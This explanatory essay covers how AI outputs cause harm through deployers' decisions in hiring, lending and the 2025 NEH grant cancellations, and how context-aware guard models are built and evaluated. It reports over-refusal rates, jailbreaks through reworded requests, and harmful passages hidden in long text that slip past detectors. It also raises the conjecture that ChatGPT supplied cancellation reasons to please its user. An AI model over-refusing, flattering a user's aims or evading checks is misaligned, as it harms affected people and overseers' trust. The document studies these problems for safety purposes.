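# AI outputs that do harm through their use: context-aware moderation, decision audits and the placement of checks

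## What it means for harm to lie in the use of an output

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Employers use them to sort job applications, lenders to summarise loan files, and government agencies to label documents. The model usually has a safety filter, which is software that checks the text going in and coming out and blocks anything that falls into a list of harmful categories. These filters suit text that is harmful to read or possess, such as a threat or instructions for a weapon. They are poorly suited to cases where the harm lies in what an organisation does with the text. For example, a recommendation to reject a job applicant can be courteous and on topic, but a qualified person can still miss out on the job because the employer acts on it.

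The company that builds a model or AI system and offers it to others is the provider. The organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer or lender, is the deployer. The person harmed is often neither, and never types a prompt or sees a reply. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. A job applicant is in the same position. Applicants typically get a rejection email and never see the output that led to it, so they cannot complain about that output as a user could about an abusive reply.

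### How content classifiers work

The core of a safety filter is a classifier, a program that labels a prompt or response by content category, usually so that other software can block or flag it. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the response before it reaches the user.

Microsoft publishes a detailed description of the filter in Foundry, its service for building applications on AI models. Neural-network classifiers grade each piece of text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and they do so separately for four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Whoever configures the filter then picks a threshold for each category. Set to "low", the filter flags everything from low severity upwards; set to "high", it flags only the gravest material. Text that the classifier grades as safe always passes.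 (Microsoft's table calls "low" the least restrictive setting, which looks like a slip, since that setting catches the most.)

OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text for harmfulness, follows a similar plan with finer categories. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, describe its output as a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, which fall under harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each category also carries a yes-or-no flag, and OpenAI does not disclose the score at which the flag goes up. For their own experiments, which used the scores to steer models away from harmful answers, Saglam and Kalogerias boiled the categories down to one number:

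h(y) = max over c of s_c(y)

Here y is the response and s_c(y) is its score in category c. A response counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. The scores depend on meaning as well as vocabulary. A polite reply can still contain instructions for a crime, and the API has a category for such instructions.

But the formula's only input is y, so identical responses get the same score. "Does not meet the requirements, do not advance" scores the same whether the applicant lacks the qualification or holds it.

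No category on either list covers an unfair decision. The nearest is Microsoft's "hate and fairness", which covers language that attacks people or discriminates against them. One of Microsoft's examples of medium severity is "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers." A model could reject every applicant over sixty without writing anything like that. "Employment discrimination" appears in Microsoft's documentation only in the section on images, where it refers to pictures that depict such discrimination. Microsoft also lists a control named "task adherence", which detects mismatches between what a user asked for and what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling other software) does. If an employer tells an agent to weed out weak applicants and it weeds out the wrong ones, its actions may still match the instruction.

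### Text, prediction, decision and outcome

Suppose a lender's model returns the line "repayment score: 62". The text is that line, and it is harmless. The prediction is the model's estimate about the applicant, here 62 on the lender's scale. The decision is whether the lender grants the loan, and it depends on a cut-off that isn't in the text. A lender with a cut-off of 60 would grant the loan, but one with a cut-off of 65 would refuse it. The outcome is what happens to the applicant afterwards. Someone who gets the loan may repay it or default, and someone who is refused may borrow elsewhere at a worse rate or go without.

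"Prediction" has a slightly broader meaning here than usual, covering labels, rankings, recommendations and summaries as well as scores, because each conveys something about a person that somebody else may act on. An officer who bases a decision on a summary treats it much like a prediction, even though it may not look like one.

Outcomes are also the hardest of the four to observe. An applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it, so a lender who wrongly refuses good borrowers gets little evidence of the mistake.

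Researchers on fairness in machine learning distinguish two kinds of harm that occur at different points along this chain. Allocational harm is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity from a person or group, such as a job, a loan or a place on a course. Representational harm lies in how a text or image portrays people, for instance through stereotypes or demeaning language. Ziems and colleagues' survey lists the two under separate headings. A joke about forgetful pensioners does representational harm even if nobody acts on it. Allocational harm doesn't require demeaning language, since even a polite refusal can unfairly deny someone an opportunity. Representational harm can also lead to allocational harm, as when a hiring committee reads reference letters in which a model has described men as brilliant and women as pleasant. Content classifiers can in principle detect representational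 harm because it is in the text, whereas allocational harm occurs when a decision is made.

### Two refusals

Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, an employer has advertised for a payroll clerk with three years' experience. The employer's model compares each application with the advertisement and writes about one applicant, "Does not meet the requirements, do not advance." A recruiter with two hundred applications to review follows the recommendation. In the second, a lender's model condenses a forty-page application file into half a page without making a recommendation, and a loan officer decides from the summary.

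The simplest error in either text is a false statement. The job applicant has four years of payroll work at two firms that later merged, but the model counted only the time at the second. The loan summary reports two missed payments, but the file contains only one, and the loan applicant's bank has since acknowledged that one as its own error. Both texts are civil and relevant, so someone has to open the file to find the mistake.

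Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence can be true. The summary includes the fall of a third in the applicant's income in spring but leaves out the permanent contract that starts in June. Requiring the model to include everything would not help, because a summary is meant to leave things out. The one-line recommendation to the recruiter also omits the applicant's bookkeeping certificate, which the advertisement accepted in place of one year's experience.

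The facts may also be right but the reason unlawful. For example, the model might mark the applicant down for a fourteen-month break that the CV explains as maternity leave, while the text still gives only "the requirements" as the reason. In the lending case, the summary might accurately note that the applicant has recently divorced, and the officer might refuse the loan for that reason, although American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. The sentence about the divorce is true and inoffensive, and it would do no harm in a different document, but the officer does wrong by using it to refuse the loan.

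Finally, the fault may not be visible in any single case. The payroll applicant may have been a borderline candidate whom a careful recruiter could reasonably have accepted or rejected. If the model rejects borderline women more often than borderline men, fewer women reach the interview, yet each rejection looks defensible on its own. Similarly, the loan summaries might open with the risks when the applicant has a foreign name and with the strengths otherwise. Detecting such patterns requires comparing many files, for instance by checking what share of each group receives the favourable decision.

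The employer's model produces something close to a finished decision, while the lender has a person between the model's output and the decision. Whether that person helps is an empirical question, but an officer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

### The humanities grants of 2025

A recent American lawsuit provides a real case with an unusually full record. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and public programmes. In early April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit created that year within the Executive Office of the President, terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. The account of what happened comes from Judge McMahon's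 (2026) ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

Executive orders had required agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated their own grants as high, medium or low in DEI content, or as "not applicable". Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no experience of grant-making or the humanities, then took the grants rated "not applicable" and pasted the short spreadsheet description of each into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no, add an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for the model. Neither Fox nor Nate Cavanaugh, the colleague who ran the review with him, read the grant applications.

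ChatGPT answered yes for restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, saying the work would celebrate the culture of the period. It answered yes for digitising old Boston Pops broadcasts, which would share "valuable cultural heritage", and for a whaling museum's new pavilion. Fortune (2026), citing the court documents, reported that the cuts also included a museum's $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning.

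McMahon offers two explanations for the odd labels. The first is that the question was only whether a project related "at all" to DEI, so a passing reference to history, culture or identity was often enough to qualify. This fits the record well. The second is that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. This is an untested conjecture about how the model works.

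Most of these replies would presumably pass any of the filters described above, because they are bland, brief and on topic. A filter that did flag one might well do so for an irrelevant reason. Microsoft grades even neutral historical references to the Holocaust as medium severity for violence. A filter set to flag medium severity could therefore flag the reply about an anthology of Jewish fiction on the Holocaust, which DOGE had also marked as DEI, and let through the reply about the Boston Pops.

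Fox copied the labels and their "rationales" into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had produced them. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused and sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. According to the complaint, one grant holder, the philosopher Katalin Balog, had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her $60,000 fellowship, then lost the rest of the money partway through the year.

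On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument and held DOGE responsible as the deployer, because it had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government also could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a label and kept the grant.

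More accurate labels from the model would not have made the terminations lawful either. By McMahon's count, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it had marked them as related to DEI. Some of the labels were absurd and others were plausible, such as the one on a study of deaths at federal boarding schools for Native American children. McMahon held both kinds of termination unlawful because the government may not withdraw a grant for the viewpoint it attributes to the work.

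The effect of the labels is less clear. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only around 40 from the Biden years, so most of the grants without a DEI label lost their funding too. For many projects, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but did not order immediate payment. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the equal-protection question is among those being considered by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. ACLS has separately appealed to that court over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with argument set for 29 May 2026.

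People propose four responses to this kind of harm. Some would keep moderation but have it judge each output in light of who asked for it, for what purpose and under which rules (context-aware moderation). Others think no reading of the text can be enough and want safeguards placed where people use the outputs. A third group would audit decisions made using the outputs across many cases, and a fourth would have the law attach duties to particular uses, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the text.

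## The case for judging outputs with more context

The case for context-aware moderation starts from the fact that the same words can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine two people writing "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a thirteen-year-old. The message is a grooming tactic if it comes from an adult stranger, but innocent if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A classifier that sees only the message must give both the same score.

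*Shieldstral* (2026) makes the same point about products. It presents a guard model, a language model that judges the prompts and outputs of other models. Text that suits a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health platform, yet most guard models label it the same way in both places.

Adding context changes the earlier scoring formula from h(y) to h(y, z), where z is whatever the moderator knows about the setting. Identical outputs can then get different scores.

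### What a moderator can be told

The easiest context to supply is the conversation, meaning the prompt that led to the output and any earlier turns. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of guard models that can classify a single message, a reply or a full chat. The conversation matters even for simple rudeness. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) judged social media posts one at a time and lists this as a limitation, because whether a reply is rude may depend on the thread above it. In the payroll case, the prompt contains the advertisement and the application, so a guard that reads it has far more information than one that reads only the verdict.

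A guard can also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. The deployer might state there that the model screens applicants for a payroll job and that a recruiter will act on its answers. The guard then doesn't have to infer the purpose, although the deployer's statement is its only evidence.

The deployer's written policy defines what counts as a violation in that organisation. *SingGuard* (2026) tests whether guards apply the policy by adding and deleting rules while keeping the content the same, so that the correct label for a text changes with the rules in force.

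The user's role also matters. An insurer's medical officer may need a summary of someone's health records that a sales agent at the same firm should never see. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that uses information about the caller to pick the applicable policy from a tree of policies before judging the text. It picked the correct policy in 93.1% of 7,033 test cases.

The last kind of context is the output's destination. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires removing restricted fields from a report before releasing it externally. A report that contains those fields breaks the rule if it goes to the press but is fine if it stays inside the organization. Destination is the kind of context most closely tied to harm through use, because it concerns what happens to the text after the model has written it.

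### How a guard reads a policy

A conventional classifier learns its categories from examples. As OpenAI describes the process, people write a policy, label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under it, and train the classifier on the labelled texts. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and learns whatever distinguishes the texts labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. If the policy changes, people have to retrain the classifier, often on new labels.

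A policy-reading guard receives the policy's text each time it judges something, so a deployer can quickly change how it judges content by editing the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to classify, works through the policy step by step in writing, and returns a verdict along with that reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might write a policy on posts about cheating, or a review site one on fake reviews.

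*AdaGuard* (2026) states the task formally. The guard receives a text x and a list of policies P = (p₁, …, p_K), and for each policy it must return a verdict:

v_k ∈ {compliance, violation}, for k = 1, …, K

The number and wording of policies can differ from one request to the next, so the guard has to handle policies that weren't in its training data. AdaGuard can write out its reasoning for every policy, for none, or only for those it predicts will be difficult.

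Shieldstral cuts this down to a single yes-or-no question, which the operator writes in ordinary language. The model computes a raw score for "yes" and one for "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The model flags the content when s passes 0.5. To make the model take the question into account, its developers trained it on the same text paired with different questions. For a message encouraging arson, the correct answer is "yes" if the question is about physical violence and "no" if it is about a related category. A model that responded only to alarming text would get half of these wrong.

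The question in this format can be about more than violence or hate. An employer could ask, "Does this recommendation overlook a qualification that the advertisement accepts?" This flexibility is a large part of the format's appeal, because no fixed list of categories would include such a question.

This flexibility takes computing time. *LPG* (2026) points out that the guard now has to read a possibly long document, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches. Jev-Guard, designed for speed, takes an average of 240 milliseconds to choose a policy and apply it.

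Companies now also provide ready-made policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published a set of teen-safety rules formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. There is no obvious reason a regulator or trade body couldn't do the same for hiring.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the application it appears in. Deployers can treat this content as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. To find training examples, the team trained one model to be strict and another to be loose, ran both over the data, and labeled content controversial when the two models classified it differently.

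The scores show why a single line between safe and unsafe was a problem. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode on ToxicChat, a public set of prompts. On Aegis, another public set, it does better in strict mode (91.4%) than in loose mode (76.0%). The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different thresholds for calling a prompt unsafe.

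But the third label only indicates that context matters, without supplying any. Qwen3Guard's category of "unethical acts" includes discrimination and injustice, so its stated scope is broader than that of the lists from Microsoft and OpenAI. The guard still judges the dialogue, though, and a strict and a loose classifier are unlikely to disagree about a sentence like "Does not meet the requirements".

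### How accurate the guards are

gpt-oss-safeguard does well on familiar tests of harmful content. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both models had an F1 of 82.9% on the company's own 2022 moderation set and just under 80% on ToxicChat. A harder test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from, so training on policies clearly helped. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that works from the policy alone.

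Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, examined guards' errors more closely by testing whether they could name every rule a conversation broke. They used frontier models to write 1,000 conversations across ten domains, including discrimination and fraud, and paired each with three policies of increasing difficulty. At the easiest level, each policy has about 16 stand-alone rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything in an invented vocabulary so that a model cannot rely on what it has already learned about safety.

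GPT-5.5, the best model overall, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It seems to handle most rules well enough individually but to make mistakes when many of them interact.

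Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a typical conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake fails the whole case. Counted rule by rule, GPT-5.5's list differed from the correct one on 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% of the rules in either list. Longer reasoning helped most on the difficult policies. Newer models will probably improve on these figures, but the kinds of mistake are still informative. Models treated claims that the chatbot had only quoted, or had denied, as claims it endorsed. They also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled them out.

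Majumdar and colleagues provide the best evidence that written policies are worth having. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and tested a range of models with different amounts of the platform's policy. Adding the detailed rules raised the models' F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

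Specialised guards did worse than general models. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of categories, scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built on scored 0.44. Shieldstral, trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of posts in a sample where people judged only 2.7% to be harmful, and about 93 of every 100 flags were wrong. Its F1 had been 91.3% on its developers' own test, which balanced harmful and harmless examples. Most recommendations and summaries in a real office are presumably fine too, so the few bad ones would be hard to find among the false alarms from a guard like this.

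People can also disagree about how to apply a policy. When two models disagreed about a post, Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team independently decide which model was right. The two agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Wording and consequences

The studies so far test whether a guard can follow rules. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, test whether a model can look past the wording of a request to the consequences of complying. Of the research on moderation, this comes closest to the harms described here. They tested models that answer requests, not separate guards, but a context-aware guard would need the same skill.

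They distinguish semantic risk, which is how alarming a request sounds, from outcome risk, which is how much harm the answer could do. Asking how to kill a Python process sounds violent, but it is a routine question about stopping a computer program. A dangerous request can also come in mild, professional language. Each request in their benchmark has a background sentence that sets the semantic risk and a question that sets the outcome risk, which gives four combinations:

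| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording | Should answer | Should refuse; answering is a "jailbreak" |
| Alarming wording | Should answer; refusing is an "over-refusal" | Should refuse |

Both errors occur when a request sounds harmful but its outcome is harmless, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues call this fault consequence-blindness. They chose 15 topics from biotechnology, finance, internet techniques, everyday life and manufacturing. For each topic they kept ten groups of four requests, with one request for each cell of the table, for a total of 600. GPT-4o wrote the requests, the researchers filtered them by hand, and GPT-4o then judged whether each of twelve models had complied.

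| Model | Harmful requests in harmless wording answered (%) | Harmless requests in alarming wording refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 17.2 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 68.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3 | 5.3 |
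| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6 | 9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8 | 46.2 |

Every model got at least 38% of either the harmful or the harmless requests wrong. Those that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too, as one would expect if they were reacting to tone. Wu and colleagues also report that models trained to reason at length do worse, mainly because they refuse too much. Their figures support this for Qwen3-30B but not for the DeepSeek models, which refused very little and answered most of the harmful requests. All twelve are open models of modest size from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

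Telling a model to consider consequences helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues tried several known attacks, including one that rewords a harmful request so that it sounds acceptable. Qwen2.5-7B complied with these reworded requests 72.8% of the time with no instruction, 35.0% with a general instruction to be safe, and 27.0% with an instruction to consider consequences. It answered 50.0% of harmless questions that contained alarming words under the consequence instruction, compared with 45.7% under the general one and 65.6% with no instruction.

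They then trained two models on 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of a request before responding. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of answering disguised harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, and Mistral-7B's from 70.1% to 20.0%. But Qwen's rate of refusing harmless requests with alarming wording rose from 26.0% to 53.2%, and Mistral's from 17.3% to 51.3%.

Most of this change had little to do with reasoning about consequences. Wu and colleagues also trained the same models on the same prompts with ordinary safety reasoning, and Qwen's two error rates were then 19.5% and 55.0%. Reasoning about consequences therefore lowered each rate by only two or three points, though it is rare in this field to improve both at once. On a separate public test of harmless requests containing alarming words, the trained Qwen model answered more than the original (70.6% against 65.6%),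 while the trained Mistral model answered slightly fewer (67.9% against 70.7%).

Wu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the activity in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests where wording and outcome agreed, and tested it on requests where they didn't. It distinguished harmful outcomes from harmless ones almost perfectly in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped in the later layers, closer to the answer. The model appears to represent the difference without using it in its answers, so better training might correct this.

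An informed reader could work out every outcome in this benchmark from the request. The finance topics, for instance, are anonymous payment, credit-card schemes and transfers between accounts. None of the 15 topics concerns hiring or lending. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the question sentence determines the outcome, but a harmlessly worded request such as "Summarise this loan file" has no fixed outcome risk. It can lead to a fair loan or an unfair refusal, depending on what the summary leaves out and what the loan officer does with it.

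Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, come a little closer, because their tasks include summarising and translating documents that a user supplies. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages. When the task was translation, just over half the passages on average led to a harmful response. The harm was still visible in the passage itself. External detectors' detection rates also fell by at least 0.25 when the harmful passage was mixed into longer harmless text. A forty-page loan file in which only one line may matter could pose a similar difficulty.

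### Errors across languages and groups

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether moderation systems respond to what a message does or only to its vocabulary. They ran a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models on published test cases in eleven languages. Some cases were hateful statements without slurs. Others were harmless messages that shared vocabulary with hateful ones, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it.

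For each system, they calculated how often it would rank a hateful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the speakers. The best system score in English was 0.87, compared with 0.99 for people.

The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 in nine of the languages, compared with 0.65 for the smallest, but scored about the same as the smallest in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The largest model missed 8.6% of the slur-free hate in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in the romanised Hindi. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that wording is a poor guide. They also tested the guards outside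 their intended job, which is judging requests to a language model. The code and case-by-case results are public.

These results are weaker evidence for context than they first appear. The native speakers saw the same text as the machines, with no policy or conversation, and mostly judged it correctly. A longer policy won't fix the errors of a guard that can't understand romanised Hindi.

Guards also treat some groups differently. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on sentences from the web and found that their verdicts tended to coincide with a blocklist of sexual vocabulary. Among sentences that simpler filters had already flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard's figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators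 would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guards flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose the sample to include many disagreements, so this isn't a general error rate.

If an employer uses the guard, such errors could themselves become allocational harms. If the employer holds back every application the guard flags, applicants who mention being transgender will wait longer than others, or lose their chance at the job, because of the safety check.

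### What the guard would need for the two refusals

A context-aware guard could catch some of the faults in the payroll rejection and the loan summary. The summary's mention of a divorce is the easiest to catch. A lender could write a rule that no summary going to a loan officer may mention marital status. To apply it, the guard needs only the summary, the rule and the destination, all of which are available. The same sentence would pass in a letter to the applicant's solicitor. A fixed list of harmful categories could not separate these two cases.

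The guard could also catch the factual errors if it read the file as well as the output. It could add up the payroll clerk's years at both firms, or count one missed payment where the summary reports two. It could find that the advertisement accepts a bookkeeping certificate in place of a year's experience. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests made mistakes with exceptions of this kind, but a single exception is far easier to handle than a policy of nearly thirty interlocking rules. A guard that makes these checks is doing the screening a second time, which may well be worth paying for but is no longer moderation in the usual sense.

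Other faults depend on facts that may not be in the file. Only the bank and the applicant know whose error the missed payment was, unless somebody adds the bank's letter about it. The permanent contract that starts in June is in the file, but only the lender knows how it weighs future income, and so whether leaving the contract out matters.

The maternity leave case is even harder to judge. The guard has access to the verdict and the CV with its fourteen-month break, but not to whether the break influenced the verdict, which the employer doesn't know either. A guard that checks one output at a time also can't detect a pattern across many borderline applicants. There is a separate dispute over whether the missing context could ever be supplied in full.

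Nearly everything on this list has to come from the deployer, who holds the files, writes the system prompt and chooses the rules. OpenAI says the developer using gpt-oss-safeguard always decides which policy applies. Relying on the deployer works when the deployer wants to avoid the harm and has made a mistake. It would not have helped with the humanities grants. A guard with the rule "flag any label used to cancel a grant for its viewpoint" might have stopped hundreds of terminations, but someone at DOGE would have had to write it, and the purpose of the exercise was to cancel grants on such labels.

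The provider is better placed to insist on a rule, but it has neither the loan file nor the lender's cut-off. The applicant could correct many of the facts but cannot give the guard any information.

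## The case that no reading of the text can be enough

Context-aware moderation depends on someone giving the guard the facts it needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in March 2024 that nobody will provide those facts for a large class of harms. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology).

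Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it, so no one can judge a model safe or unsafe without specifying a setting. Companies assume that a model can be judged on its own when they rely on red teaming, which means attacking a model before release to find its faults. Policymakers make the same assumption when they look for an amount of training computation above which a model counts as dangerous.

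The main example is phishing, in which an email tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The sender might write that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click for details. An honest colleague could send the same message. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails, including legitimate ones.

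A propagandist can similarly ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help spread disinformation. Students who cheat on their homework pose the same problem without any malice, because the model can't tell whether a question is homework.

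Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, where people use the outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of malicious addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades and work regardless of who or what wrote the email. They also think a provider can learn more by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request as it arrives, because the history may contain hundreds of requests and by then there may be an actual attack to compare them with. They admit that downstream defences place a heavy burden on everyone else. For instance, now that any photograph might be artificial, everyone has to find new ways to check what is real.

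Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Another exception is reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, but refusing every request for an email would be much harder to justify.

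### From phishing to hiring and lending

The essay is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument also applies in many cases of bias, "though less strongly", but they don't develop the point. They exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model does make sense. A loan officer who trusts an inaccurate summary is also relying too much on a flawed model, so their argument doesn't cover a good part of the harm in hiring and lending.

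The cases also differ in who withholds the context. The phisher hides the malicious page on purpose, but the employer in the payroll case has no reason to hide anything, and the CV and the advertisement are already in the prompt. Extending the argument to hiring and lending requires the extra premise that some of what makes a decision wrongful is unavailable to a guard that reads the output and the file, even when the deployer is willing to share everything it has.

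This premise holds for only some faults. A guard with an applicant's loan file can correct a miscounted payment, but the file won't contain a letter that never reached the lender or show how the lender treated other applicants.

The humanities grants are the case closest to the phishing example. A historian of public funding could reasonably ask ChatGPT whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and would get the same answers DOGE got. Nothing in the question or the answers showed that a "yes" would be used to end a grant.

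*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying some of the missing context by verifying users, for example by checking their institutional affiliation. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it starts from the observation that one request can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. It points out that safety systems usually infer those circumstances from the request itself, so users can easily fake them. Verification could help a provider decide who should get detailed answers about viruses. It would do little for the loan applicant, because the same verified lender issues both the fair and the unfair refusals.

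### The least error a text filter can make

A short calculation shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose that identical text is harmful in a share p of its uses and harmless in the rest. A filter that sees only the text has to treat all of those uses alike. If it passes the text, it is wrong in a share p of cases, and if it blocks the text, it is wrong in a share 1 − p. The lowest error rate it can achieve is therefore:

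min(p, 1 − p)

Blocking at random doesn't help. If the filter blocks the text with probability q, its error rate is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This changes linearly from p to 1 − p as q rises from 0 to 1, so it never falls below the smaller of the two.

If an employer's model writes "Does not meet the requirements, do not advance" about 10,000 applicants, and 300 of these rejections are wrongful, then p is 0.03.

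| What the filter does | Wrongful rejections stopped | Rightful rejections blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 (3%) |
| Blocks half at random | 150 | 4,850 | 5,000 (50%) |
| Blocks all 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 9,700 (97%) |

The filter with the fewest errors is right 97% of the time and stops none of the wrongful rejections, so a low error rate can be a poor guide to whether a filter is useful. Better training or a larger model would make no difference, because the filter has no information that distinguishes the 300 from the other 9,700.

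Extra information can lower the limit only if it picks out cases that are more likely than not to be wrongful. Suppose the guard also has data showing that 1,000 of the applicants have a career break on their CVs, and that 120 of the 300 wrongful rejections fall in this group. A rejection in the group is then four times as likely to be wrongful as one in the whole pool (12% against 3%). But if the guard blocked all 1,000, it would block 880 rightful rejections and miss the other 180 wrongful ones, making 1,060 errors, compared with 300 if it passed everything.

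A guard that compared each CV with the advertisement might manage that. If it blocked 250 rejections, 200 of them wrongful, and missed another 100 wrongful ones, it would make 150 errors, counting the 50 legitimate rejections it blocked. That is half the original total.

All this counts both kinds of error equally, which is often unreasonable. Blocking a rejection may only mean that a recruiter reads the application again, while missing a wrongful one may cost somebody a job. If a miss costs c_m and a needless block costs c_b, blocking makes sense when:

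p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_b

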